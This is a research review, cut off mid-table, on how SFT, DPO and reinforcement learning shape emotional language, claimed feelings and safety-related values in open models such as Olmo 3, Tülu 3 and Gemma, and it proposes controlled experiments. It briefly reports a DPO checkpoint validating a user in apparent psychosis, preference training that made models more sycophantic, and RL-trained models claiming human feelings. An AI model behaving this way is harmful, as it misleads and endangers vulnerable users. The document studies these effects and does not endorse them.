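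Instruct SFT and DPO changed the ranking most, Think SFT changed it less, and reinforcement learning changed it least. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because its rewards were all checkable. If that is right, the result may not carry over to Olmo's Think models, whose reinforcement learning also rewards the quality of chat replies.

The small effect of Think SFT is the most surprising result, since the model first learns to act as an assistant at that stage. One possible reason is that conversation and safety examples each make up only about 4% of the Think SFT data. For a study of emotion, this is another reason to measure the effect of Instruct SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model.

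Values related to safety, including "trauma responsiveness" and "age and developmental appropriateness", rose as a group during SFT and fell during DPO, while values such as "luxury" and "goal orientation" increased. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the DPO change to the model refusing less often.

Safety-related values can fall without a fall in emotional language. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the DPO checkpoint had learned to validate what a user said during apparent psychosis. Validation counts as empathy towards the user under the definitions used here, so the same reply could score lower on safety and higher on empathy. This is a single case, but Sun and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of values differ along two main directions, one from safe to unsafe and the other, at right angles to it, from emotion to logic. Emotional values could therefore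 plausibly change separately from safety-related ones.

The method would also miss some changes in emotional tone, because each question records only which of two values came out ahead. If DPO made every reply warmer and raised both values in each question by the same amount, the winners and the ranking would stay the same. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model's emotional tone is stable.

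### Whether DPO amplifies what SFT taught

Two other studies compare training stages in the same lineages. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how strongly assigning a persona affects a model and how those effects change at each stage. It calculates the total change relative to the starting size as $\|y-x\|/\|x\|$, where $x$ and $y$ are the effects before and after a stage. For Olmo 3, this was 0.892 at SFT and 0.868 at DPO, and the final stage changed almost nothing. SFT and DPO also both mattered for the value rankings, while the last stage hardly did.

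Of the two stages that made large changes, DPO mostly strengthened the existing persona effects, while SFT rearranged them much more. The researchers tested how well multiplying the effects before a stage by a single number $g$ predicted the effects after it, so that $y \approx gx$. For DPO in Olmo 3, the squared error of this prediction was 27% of the error from assuming no change, and in Tülu 3 it was 22%. Scaling therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the change DPO made. In Olmo 3, DPO increased the overall size of the effects by a factor of 1.80.

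If emotional language behaved the same way, SFT would determine a model's emotional habits and DPO would strengthen them, so a slightly effusive assistant would become clearly effusive. But the safety-related values moved in opposite directions at the two stages, which amplification alone can't explain. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) is also evidence against a general rule. It tracked unintended behaviours that Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data through the DPO and RLVR checkpoints. Some became stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. In general, though, the behaviours did not disappear.

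That persistence is probably the most useful result for tracing emotional language. If a model learns from GPT-4's replies to open every condolence with the same phrase, DPO may change how often the model uses it but is unlikely to remove the habit entirely.

A researcher could test whether DPO amplifies emotional patterns learned in SFT by scoring the warmth of responses to 40 empathy prompts and 40 matched neutral controls at both checkpoints, then subtracting each control's score from its matching prompt's. If the DPO differences are close to a fixed multiple of the SFT differences, DPO has mainly strengthened an existing pattern. If some prompts gain warmth while others lose it, DPO has taught the model something new. The average change between checkpoints can't distinguish these cases.

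It would also help to know when within a stage the change occurs. *Value Drifts* (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models open-ended questions on topics such as immigration at several steps during SFT and preference tuning, classified the stance of each reply, and measured how far and how quickly the model's stance moved. The same two measures would work for claimed feelings, with replies classified as "claims a feeling", "denies having feelings" or "neither".

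### Judgements about emotional situations

Post-training might also change how a model understands emotions, which could affect how it writes about them. *Too Categorical to be Human* tests this with CoRE, a benchmark that covers 15 emotions and 17 appraisal dimensions, or ways a person can judge a situation, such as how pleasant it is. Averaging a model's ratings for an emotion on each dimension gives a profile of 17 numbers. The further apart two profiles are, the more sharply the model separates those emotions. Models separate emotions more sharply than people do.

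The sharp separation was already present in Olmo 3 7B after mid-training, and post-training left it unchanged. The researchers had considered post-training a possible cause because earlier research found that it makes models' outputs less diverse, and a model whose answers vary less will also produce more sharply defined profiles. They ran the benchmark on six checkpoints, one from late in pretraining (step 999,000), one from mid-training, and the rest from post-training, including the DPO checkpoint of the Instruct branch.

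This makes SFT and DPO unlikely sources of the effect in Olmo 3. Instruction-style training in general can't be ruled out, because Olmo's mid-training data already includes instructions and reasoning traces. Learning to answer rating questions could also contribute. A pretraining checkpoint that often misreads a rating scale will give noisy ratings, which blur the profiles. Any sharpening between pretraining and mid-training might then reflect a better grasp of the task rather than a change in how the model distinguishes guilt from sadness.

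Ratings are weak evidence of how a model expresses emotion, but this result suggests that if Olmo's condolences change during post-training, it is probably not because the model has learned a different concept of grief.

### Emotion patterns inside the network

Measurements of a model's internal activity can test this idea more directly. The usual method, from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with short stories that each depict one of 171 emotions. Researchers record the network's activations while it reads the stories, then calculate a vector for each emotion $e$:

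$$v_e=\bar a_e-\bar a$$

Here $\bar a_e$ is the average activation over the stories about that emotion, and $\bar a$ is the average over all the stories. Vectors for similar emotions lie close together, and the main axis runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions.

The map doesn't depend on post-training. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure with 205,200 new stories on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. An emotion's position along the main axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant it is, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Part of the structure is present before the network processes any context, since vectors built from the token embeddings alone reached a correlation of 0.48. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the stories, so the map shows how Gemma represents emotions as Claude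 portrays them in fiction.

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), Hollowell compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The tuned versions had been through all of Google's post-training, so this is another endpoint comparison. Averaged over the three sizes, tuning raised the correlation between the main axis of the emotion representations and pleasantness ratings by 0.056. It lowered the correlation between the second axis and arousal ratings by 0.083, although Hollowell had predicted a rise. Both changes were below Hollowell's preset threshold of 0.15. That threshold was stricter than the data required, and a less strict analysis found that both shifts were consistent in direction. Tuning therefore changed the representations slightly but preserved their overall geometry.

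The fall in the arousal correlation is a different result from Anthropic's finding that post-training seemed to lower arousal in Claude. Hollowell measured how closely one axis of the map matches human ratings, while Anthropic measured which emotion patterns became more or less active. Post-training could lower a model's arousal without changing the accuracy of its arousal axis.

Hollowell also measured activity on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. Each emotion's reading is the similarity between its vector and the model's average activation, and the 171 readings make up the model's profile.

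| Gemma 2 size | Correlation between base and tuned profiles | After subtracting each model's mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.997 | 0.833 |
| 9B | 0.999 | −0.121 |
| 27B | 0.999 | 0.954 |

Much of the agreement in the first column comes from each model's mean activation, which contributes to every reading, so the column is not strong evidence that tuning changed nothing. Subtracting the mean leaves the part that varies between dialogues. Agreement on that part remains high at 27B, drops somewhat at 2B and disappears at 9B, where a few highly variable dimensions cause the disagreement. Two models' profiles can therefore correlate above 0.99 even when the models respond differently to particular conversations.

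In the 27B model, the ten emotions that fell most included "regretful", "remorseful", "guilty", "sorry" and "self-critical", along with "nostalgic" and "sentimental". The ten that rose most included "resigned", "docile" and "indifferent", as well as "nervous" and "anxious". These shifts correlated only weakly with those at 2B (0.23) and 9B (0.17), so the apparent move toward detachment may be specific to the 27B model.

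The evidence for guilt is more consistent. Hollowell also measured how far tuning moved each of the 171 emotions on the map, and "regretful", "guilty" and "remorseful" were among the 13 that moved most at every size. Post-training may particularly affect moral emotions, since assistants apologize so often, but Hollowell detected no such effect when testing a set of eight chosen in advance. Only seven of them entered the analysis, too few to rule out a large effect.

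Anthropic found that post-training strengthened Claude's pattern for "reflective", but in Gemma 2 27B the same pattern was among the ten that fell most. Overall, Hollowell found at most a weak relationship between the two models' shifts. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, because the measurements used different prompts and researchers recorded the activations at different points in the text. In both models, the shifts in early layers were also largely unrelated to those in late layers, so measuring a different layer could produce a different list of emotions.

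Hollowell, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2026) compared base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that tuning largely preserved the ordering of emotions along the main axes but made the distances between neighbouring emotions more distorted. This agrees with the Gemma result on the overall map, but again doesn't separate the effects of SFT and DPO.

### When the representation stays and the answer changes

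If post-training leaves most of the map in place, a change in emotional language may come from how the model uses that map. The clearest stage-by-stage evidence for a change in use concerns a different judgement, whether a text was written by a person or an AI. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions to make this judgement about German texts. He compared their answers with those of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

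The probes separated the two kinds of text well, so the models represented the difference, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often reversed them. Laubrock measured how well the answers separated the texts with $d'$, the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of text in units of its spread. A $d'$ of 0 means the answers carry no information. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering $d'$ by 0.34 on average across the model families. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change happened during SFT.

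Laubrock then transferred internal states between checkpoints to locate the change. From the middle layers onwards, it was carried by the states at the positions after the text, where the model reads the question and prepares an answer, rather than by the states for the text itself. So in these layers, SFT had mainly changed how the models turned the information into an answer.

Post-training can also help. On a second task, judging whether negated statements are true, it corrected answers that several base models had got wrong even though probes could read the truth from their activations. A small amount of data can determine whether answers improve or become inverted. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements to a fine-tuning set, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves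 changed little.

Claims and denials of feeling could work in a similar way. Suppose the internal pattern for sadness is equally active at the base and SFT checkpoints when the model reads about a dog's death. If the SFT model denies being sad when asked "Does this make you sad?", SFT has changed the answer but not the pattern. This would show where in the model the training had its effect. It wouldn't show that the model is hiding a feeling, since the active pattern may only represent the user's sadness.

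The analogy is limited, partly because Laubrock could check authorship against a correct answer, which isn't possible for "Are you sad?" Preference tuning can also change more than the reply. Soligo and colleagues found that the DPO stage they added to Gemma lowered a measure of internal emotion as well as the distress in its text. The missing experiment would run Hollowell's emotion vectors and a set of emotion prompts on the same Olmo 3 checkpoints, giving each stage both an internal and an external score.

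### SFT or preference tuning, for each kind of expression

SFT is the more likely source of changes in claims and denials of feeling, mainly because its training mixtures include CoCoNot's "humanizing" requests. The persistence of habits in Tülu 3 suggests that later stages would change how often models make these claims and denials more than they would remove them. No one has measured this directly, and DPO could be the more likely source if its preferred replies contain noticeably more or fewer denials than the rejected ones.

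The evidence that preference tuning can have a large effect on empathy is stronger than the evidence that it normally does. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) combined four public preference datasets and used a language model to label the values in each reply. For each of 15 values, including empathy, honesty and humour, they kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed the value, made that reply the preferred one, and trained models on those pairs with DPO. They started from base, SFT and instruct versions of OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and from base and instruct versions of Mistral Nemo. The Llama SFT version was Ai2's Tülu 3 checkpoint.

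Arora and colleagues found that training on each of 15 values, including legality and privacy, made the models use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic. This suggests that the cause is something the training runs share, such as the kind of conversation in the datasets or DPO itself. Models can apparently become more validating without being taught empathy.

Their counts also show that ordinary preference data didn't consistently reward or penalise empathy, creativity or honesty. Of the 66,509 pairs in which only one reply expressed empathy, the empathetic reply was the original winner in 47%. The figure was 51% for creativity and 45% for honesty, but only 38% for deception. Before the researchers flipped the pairs, then, these datasets gave DPO almost no overall signal to make a model more empathetic.

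The empathy figure is less certain than the others. When people checked a sample of replies labelled as empathetic, they confirmed the label for only 38%, the lowest rate for any of the 15 values. Arora and colleagues think this is because annotators expect some empathy from any assistant and only mark it when a reply goes further. Such labelling errors tend to pull the split towards 50%, so the true preference could be further from even. The datasets also aren't the mixtures that Ai2 used for Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, where the balance might differ. Repeating the count on those mixtures would show whether we should expect DPO to have changed empathy in the released checkpoints.

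The persona results are the closest guide to general emotional tone, and they suggest that SFT sets the style and DPO makes it more pronounced. This predicts only how strong the tone will be, not which emotions will appear, and the reversal in Olmo's safety-related values shows that the prediction can fail.

The total effect of post-training is known only for distress, and the stage responsible is unknown. If distress behaves like values, reinforcement learning is the least likely cause in Olmo's Instruct branch, since it barely changed the ranking. This reasoning is weaker for the 32B Think model, whose average safety score changed considerably during the longer reinforcement learning of Olmo 3.1, so the effect on its distress would need to be measured separately.

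## Testing a stage by retraining it

Moving from SFT to DPO changes both the objective and the training replies, so comparing released checkpoints can't show which of the two altered a model's emotional language. To separate their effects, a researcher has to retrain from the same checkpoint, changing one at a time.

### The same replies under two objectives

The clean way to compare SFT with DPO is to use the same warm replies in both. Suppose each prompt comes with two condolences, one warm and one flat, that are similar in length and give the same advice. Starting from the same checkpoint, one run does SFT on the warm replies, and another does DPO with the warm replies preferred and the flat ones rejected. Both runs train on the same warm text, so any difference between them comes from the objective, including its use of the rejected replies.

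The two objectives are closely related. SFT moves the parameters along $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, the direction that makes the warm reply more likely. DPO moves them along

$$\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad w = 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT update. The second makes the rejected reply less likely. $w$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to rank the preferred reply above the rejected one.

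With enough training, SFT therefore pulls the rate of a phrase towards its rate in the demonstrations, while DPO shifts the rate up or down from wherever it started. Suppose a claimed feeling appears in 5% of preferred replies and 10% of rejected ones, independently, and nothing else differs between them. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-odds of a claimed feeling fall by 0.75.

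| Rate before training | After SFT on the preferred replies | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 17% |
| 4% | 5% | 2% |

In the first row, SFT removes more claimed feelings than DPO. In the second, SFT adds claimed feelings and DPO removes them, although the preferred replies are identical. Real training stops well before either optimum, but the example shows why we shouldn't expect one objective to always remove more claimed feelings than the other.

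The test would be stronger with two more runs, one using SFT on the flat replies and one using DPO with the flat replies preferred. Almost any further training changes a model's tone a little, but changes common to the warm and flat versions of a run cancel in the difference between them. Half that difference estimates the effect of the warmth.

A learning rate that suits SFT may be far too high or too low for DPO, so giving both runs the same rate isn't a fair comparison. It's better to try several rates for each objective and compare runs that moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence on ordinary prompts. Every run needs to start from the same checkpoint, since Liu and colleagues found that a method's effect depends on the training that came before it. Each setup also needs to be run with at least three seeds.

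### Calming Gemma

In the best-known retraining experiment on emotional language, Soligo and colleagues tried to train Google's Gemma 3 27B to stop expressing distress, a tendency they had traced to its post-training.

The researchers first tried prompting Gemma, telling it that it was naturally calm and adding encouragement to each rejection of its answers. In three-turn conversations about impossible puzzles, this lowered mean frustration from 4.3 to 2 out of 10, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. They then made training data from Gemma's own calm replies, keeping only conversations in which every turn scored 0 or 1 and deleting the encouragement.

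Both runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Calm replies | 650 | 280, each paired with a frustrated reply |
| Other data | 500 general instruction examples from Olmo 3's SFT data | None |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Parameter updates, at 8 examples each | About 288 | 35 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
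| LoRA rank and scaling factor | 64 and 128 | 64 and 64 |
| $\beta$ | Not applicable | 0.1 |

SFT did not reduce frustration even on the kind of puzzle it trained on. DPO cut the average share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. Its training pairs covered only puzzles and at most three turns, but the improvement extended to ordinary questions and eight-turn conversations. On the eight-turn puzzles, the highest score for any reply was 10 for the original Gemma, 9 after SFT and 3 after DPO. The DPO model did no worse than the original on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding. In conversations that another model improvised to provoke it, the DPO model showed less negative emotion than the original, about as much as Llama 70B and Qwen 32B but more than OLMo.

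Of the 280 rejected replies in the pairs, 247 scored only 3 or 4, and 33 scored 5 or more. DPO therefore trained mostly on moderate frustration but still removed nearly all extreme frustration, perhaps because extreme replies build up from moderate ones in earlier turns.

### Why the demonstrations failed

Soligo and colleagues suspect that longer replies gave the model more chances to express emotion. SFT on the calm replies nearly doubled the average reply length, to 836 words, on puzzles with aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic rejections. SFT on the second set of demonstrations, teacherly answers, lengthened replies further and slightly raised frustration, most of all on simple questions.

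This can only be part of the explanation. The calm demonstrations averaged 380 words, compared with 698 for the original Gemma's replies to the same questions, so copying them should have made replies shorter. The SFT model learned to use proportionally more words and fewer numbers and symbols, as its demonstrations did, but it didn't learn their length or calm. The 500 general examples may have contributed, since the DPO run didn't include them. Running SFT without them would show whether they matter.

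The wording of the calm replies suggests another explanation. A reply could score 0 and still include "I am clearly struggling with this puzzle" or "I feel terrible", and SFT makes those phrases more likely. In DPO, most of that effect cancels when the rejected reply is equally apologetic, leaving the contrast with phrases such as "I am deeply frustrated with myself". The published pairs fit this explanation, because both replies usually open by agreeing with the user and apologizing. If it's right, SFT on replies without any self-criticism should work better.

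Some demonstrations do work, such as the calm examples in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. That dataset was larger, and it includes episodes of finding and fixing an error, which is when distress usually starts.

The Gemma experiment is not a clean comparison of SFT and DPO. The SFT demonstrations came from the same source as the preferred replies in the DPO pairs, but the SFT run used more replies, more extra data, longer training, a higher learning rate and larger LoRA scaling. Too little training is therefore an unlikely reason for its failure, although too much is possible. Running SFT on only the 280 preferred replies, at several learning rates, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

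A smaller problem is that some of the pairs may be mismatched. Soligo and colleagues describe each pair as two replies to the same question, but in one published example the preferred reply works on a coin puzzle while the rejected one adds and doubles dollar amounts. This may be a mistake in the appendix. If many pairs were mismatched, DPO would also have trained the model to favour some puzzles' content over others', though that seems unlikely to have caused such a large fall in distress.

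The experiment also gives little evidence about what preference tuning does by default. The calmer reply was the preferred one in every pair, and $\beta$ was 0.1, which lets the model move much further from the frozen copy than a value of 1 would. The ordinary preference data that Arora and colleagues examined had almost no lean towards or against empathy, so a stage trained on it might leave tone nearly unchanged.

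DPO was also better at preventing distress than at ending it. When Soligo and colleagues had the DPO model continue extremely frustrated replies, 38% of the continuations scored 5 or more. The original assistant did worse, and Gemma's base model did about as well as the DPO model. The calm replies used in training all came from conversations that had stayed calm, so the training contained no examples of recovery. Training on pairs that begin partway through a distressed reply, where one continuation calms down and the other doesn't, would test whether DPO can teach recovery.

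### Whether the change went deeper than the wording

A model could learn to avoid distressed words while the internal activity that produced them stays the same. Soligo and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

They repeated the DPO run with the added weights in only some of the network's layers. Training the last 20 layers did little, though it should have been enough if DPO only filtered the wording, because those layers are closest to the output. Training only layers 25 to 30, or only layers 30 to 35, worked almost as well as training all of them and kept mean frustration below 1.1 on every evaluation. These tests used 100 samples per evaluation, enough to show an effect of this size.

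They also measured emotion directly at each layer. They converted a layer's activations into scores for every word in the vocabulary, as if that layer were the last, and averaged the scores of 1,200 words for anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear and sadness. They expressed the averages in standard deviations from the level on ordinary chat, and subtracted any changes that random words also showed.

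In one long, frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn, and sadness later replaced anger. Given the same text, the DPO model's scores for sadness and anger never averaged above 0.2. Across 12 such conversations, negative emotion scores peaked at about 1.5 in the original model and 0.5 in the DPO model. In the original, these scores were already high before any emotional word appeared.

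Both models were tested on the same text, so the DPO model's lower score can't be explained by its own replies being calmer. But the measure depends on how close each layer is to producing emotion words, which DPO trained the model not to produce. The score could therefore fall because the model is less ready to name an emotion, even if the rest of the representation is unchanged. Anthropic's emotion vectors would be a more independent check because they come from activations recorded while the model reads stories. Soligo and colleagues warn that hidden emotions are hard to detect, since text is the only ground truth.

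### Asking for more emotion than the model samples

Gemma already wrote some calm replies, so DPO only had to make them more common. Teaching a model to write more intensely than it normally does is harder. The Llama model that Kim and Khalid trained with DPO fell well short of the valence they requested, and its arousal moved only about an eighth as far as requested.

They built the training pairs in four steps:

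1. Choose a prompt and a target, such as very pleasant and fairly calm.
2. Sample several replies from the untuned model.
3. Score each reply's valence and arousal with a trained regressor.
4. Prefer the reply closer to the target, and keep the pair only if the two distances differ by more than 0.2.

The method breaks down at the second step. Across prompts, the most extreme valence among the sampled replies averaged about 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the most extreme arousal about 0.13. If the target is 1 and the best candidate scores 0.22, DPO can reward that reply over one that scores 0.05, but there is no reply at 0.8 to reward. When asked for maximum valence, the trained model reached 0.19, close to the 0.22 average for the most extreme sampled replies.

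Kim and Khalid tried two changes. First, they drew targets evenly from the whole range, because the EmoBank targets were mostly neutral. Then they also sampled more candidates (16 per prompt) at a higher temperature, which makes unusual replies more common. The slopes below show how much the output changes for each unit of change requested, so a slope of 1 would be perfect.

| Training | Valence slope | Arousal slope | Average error on extreme valence requests |
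|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, natural targets | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| With even targets | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| With even targets and a hotter, larger pool | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 8B with both changes | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The remedy closed about a fifth of the gap to a perfect valence slope on Llama. Judging by a single training run, half of the improvement came from the targets alone and half from temperature and pool size, whose effects the experiment can't separate. Arousal hardly moved, even with the hotter pool, and varied more than valence across three seeds (a standard deviation of 0.07, against 0.02). Some of that variation may be measurement error, because the regressor is weaker on arousal.

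They also replaced the written target with learned control vectors, and the shortfall was just as large. This supports their view that the limit comes from the sampled replies, not from how the model receives the request. They didn't test this explanation directly, which they could have done, for example, by adding intensely emotional replies from another source to the pool.

Most of Tülu 3's preference pairs compare replies from other models, so they may be a source of emotional language that the model in training would seldom write. A researcher who wants to know whether a DPO stage could have made a model more emotionally intense should check the range of emotion in the preferred replies used in that stage.

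One of their examples also shows two kinds of affective expression changing together. Given a headline about autism research and a fairly positive target, the first model called the news "a very encouraging development", while the model with both changes began its reply with "I'm thrilled to hear about". The second reply is more positive and also includes a claimed feeling. Training for a more intense tone may therefore unintentionally raise the rate of claimed feelings.

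### Rewarding expressed feeling

Reinforcement learning generates new replies throughout training, so it isn't limited to a fixed pool in the same way. If a model occasionally claims a mild feeling and the reward favours such claims, they become more common, and later samples may include stronger ones. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) used this process to deliberately increase expressed feeling in an experiment called HMX-feel.

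They trained five small models (three sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B) on 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?", and kept ten more for evaluation. The model wrote four answers to each question, and GRPO favoured those with higher rewards. The original model, with the new weights switched off, rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggested inner experience, including desires, feelings and subjective awareness. Its instructions were to ignore AI identity and logical consistency. A second set of runs reversed the sign of the reward.

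Two Qwen3 4B models started from identical added weights and were trained on the same questions, one towards expressing feelings and the other in the opposite direction. When asked whether it felt anxious that its existence would end, the first answered that it did and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". The second answered, "As an AI, I don't have consciousness, emotions, or a sense of self".

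So the same algorithm and prompts can produce claims or denials of feeling, depending only on the sign of the reward. This means reinforcement learning doesn't make models warmer or colder in general. The example also shows how narrowly a model can follow its reward. The judge ignored AI identity and consistency, so an answer that spoke of being human lost no reward. When Ishikawa and colleagues asked the trained models directly whether they were human, the models said they were AI.

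The evidence that expression increased is limited. The evaluation used ten questions, and the same judge scored the answers with the same rating that the models had been trained to raise. Ishikawa and colleagues also chose the checkpoints where the evaluation score first passed 7.5, because the answers visibly changed around that score. They didn't measure whether the models became more emotional in ordinary conversation. Scoring replies to "My dog died today" before and after training would have shown whether the effect spread beyond questions about the model itself.

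The benchmark comparison has a similar gap. They found that any extra training tended to lower scores, so they compared the two opposite runs with each other instead of with the models that had no extra training. Averaged over five seeds, the versions trained towards feeling scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, for all five models. These versions also gave slightly more correct answers when a user's stated opinion might have misled them. The differences are small, and the design can't show whether claiming feelings made the models less truthful or denying feelings made them more truthful.

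Ishikawa and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over SFT partly because reversing the reward is simple and partly because they assumed that earlier training had suppressed human-like answers that the models could still produce. They didn't run SFT, so the assumption is untested. If it's correct, researchers could get those answers by sampling from the model instead of writing them.

HMX-feel explicitly rewards emotional expression, which Tülu 3's RLVR never does. HMX-feel is more relevant to the Olmo 3 Think models, where a judge rates the quality of chat replies. That judge received no instructions about feelings, so its effect on emotional expression depends on whether it rates warm replies higher than flat ones. Scoring a few hundred of each with Ai2's published judge prompt would show whether it does.

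### Two comparisons closer to a full pipeline

SFT had a larger effect than DPO in *StageWell* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained four models of 9 to 14 billion parameters to give emotional support in Chinese. The models first went through SFT on 12,445 examples, then DPO on 1,849 pairs. In each pair, the rejected reply was a flawed output from an SFT model and the preferred reply was a corrected version. An LLM judge rated how well replies acknowledged the user's emotion, from 1 to 5.

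| | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 2.81 | 4.09 | 4.18 |
| Without Gemma 3 12B | 3.25 | 4.13 | 4.21 |

SFT raised the average score by 1.28 points and DPO by 0.09. Gemma's very low starting score (1.51) inflates the SFT figure, but the gain is still 0.88 without Gemma. These results are direct evidence about empathy towards the user, but the comparison between objectives isn't fair. DPO had about 116 updates against roughly 4,700 for SFT, and its learning rate was a hundred times lower. It also started from models that already scored above 4 out of 5, and only 408 of its pairs corrected a failure to acknowledge emotion. Wang and colleagues describe DPO as a local refinement of what SFT had established. This is accurate for their pipeline, but the pipeline's design largely determined that result.

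The Olmo 3 comparison comes much closer to the clean test, although it measures capability, not emotion. Further SFT on the preferred replies lowered a development model's benchmark scores, while DPO on the pairs raised them. Ai2 concluded that the model had learned nearly all it could from imitation but could still learn from the contrast between strong and weak replies.

The same replies can help under one objective and hurt under the other, but this result doesn't establish what would happen to emotional language. Unlike a change in tone, a change in a benchmark score is clearly better or worse, and copying a reply can damage reasoning skills that the model already has. A model can pick up a tone from a few hundred examples, as the wordier Gemma shows. Scoring Ai2's two retrained models on the emotion prompts would be an easy extension, if the SFT version is available.

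### When to expect demonstrations or rewards to dominate

Demonstrations should have a larger effect than preference pairs when the model seldom produces the behaviour on its own and the training data show it consistently. A base model that continues "my dog died today" in the owner's voice rarely produces condolences, so preference tuning has few to reinforce. The same should hold for claims and denials of feeling if the SFT mixture answers nearly every question about the model's feelings the same way. SFT could teach such a behaviour, while pairs sampled from the untuned model would barely change it. The clean test would refute this if DPO from a base checkpoint, using pairs sampled from that checkpoint, changed empathy as much as SFT on the preferred replies did. The model's own samples would then matter less than Kim and Khalid's results suggest.

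Preference tuning should have a larger effect than SFT when the model already produces both kinds of reply and the pairs consistently favour one. Both conditions held for Gemma, which produced calm and distressed replies, and the pairs favoured the calm ones. The prediction would fail if SFT on the same 280 replies, with a suitable learning rate and no other data, cut high-frustration replies to around 1%. It would also need revising if DPO worked equally well with rejected replies that were wrong but calm, because the improvement would then come from something other than the contrast in emotion.

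Reinforcement learning should change emotional language most when its reward depends on tone, and the change should be in the direction the reward favors. A reward that only checks answers should have a smaller and less predictable effect. A large change in empathy that repeats across several seeds of a run that rewards only mathematics would be the strongest counterexample. Ai2's RL-Zero models for mathematics allow a first test, but with only one released run per setting, they can't show whether a change would repeat.

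None of these predictions shows which objective was responsible in a particular released model. For Tülu 3 8B, this can be tested by training the SFT checkpoint further on only the preferred replies from the published preference mixture, then comparing its emotional language with that of the released DPO checkpoint. If the two shift by similar amounts, the preferred replies are enough to explain the change. If the new model stays close to the SFT checkpoint, the contrast with the rejected replies explains the change. The new model could also move in the opposite direction from the DPO checkpoint, as in the 4% row of the first table, which would mean that the preferred replies are more emotional than the SFT model's but less emotional than the rejected ones.

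## Finding the training examples behind a shift

Retraining can show that a stage's data made a model's language warmer or colder. To undo the change, a developer also has to know which of several hundred thousand examples to edit.

### Counting emotion in the data

The simplest check is to score the training text with the same judge and rubric that scored the checkpoints' replies. For SFT, the rate in the demonstrations matters most, because training pulls the model towards it. Suppose the base model claims a feeling in 30% of its replies to questions about itself, and the SFT checkpoint does so in 8%. A rate of 2% in the demonstrations' replies to such questions would be enough to explain the drop, while a rate of 25% would mean the cause is something else. The comparison has to use the same kind of prompt, because mathematics and code fill so much of each mixture that the rate over all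 replies would be close to zero whatever the conversations contained.

For preference tuning, the researcher scores both replies in each pair and compares the scores. This is affordable even for a whole dataset. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that it costs about $500 to have an LLM judge rate all 378,341 pairs in OLMo 2's preference data.

Studies of other preference datasets give mixed results. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice and found significantly more emotional validation in the preferred ones. Arora and colleagues found almost no preference for empathy across a broader set of conversations. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of replies that people had judged, scoring how each reply treated the user's claims on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit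 validation.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more validating | Equal | Preferred reply less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Leaving out ties, the more validating reply won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The gaps are larger in particular kinds of conversation. When the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the lean towards validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. A count for Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 should therefore report personal messages separately. Its results could also differ from these, because language models, not people, determined which reply won in most of Ai2's pairs.

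*FIGS* (2026) reports that the validation scorer in *ELEPHANT* flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings. This works for counting empathetic responses, but a graded score is better for comparing them, because a yes-or-no flag gives "that sounds hard" the same score as three sentences of consolation.

### Scoring a warm and a flat reply with a reward model

Counting shows whether the preferred replies are warmer, but not whether warmth helped get them chosen, since a warmer reply may also be longer or more useful. Anyone with one graphics card can test this with a reward model. Ai2 published one with Tülu 3, and a researcher can use it to score replies to the same message that differ only in emotion. The four openings below reply to "My dog died today" in nine words each, and the same two sentences of practical advice would follow each of them.

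| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| Flat | "There are a few things to do this week." |
| Empathy | "That must hurt, and of course you miss her." |
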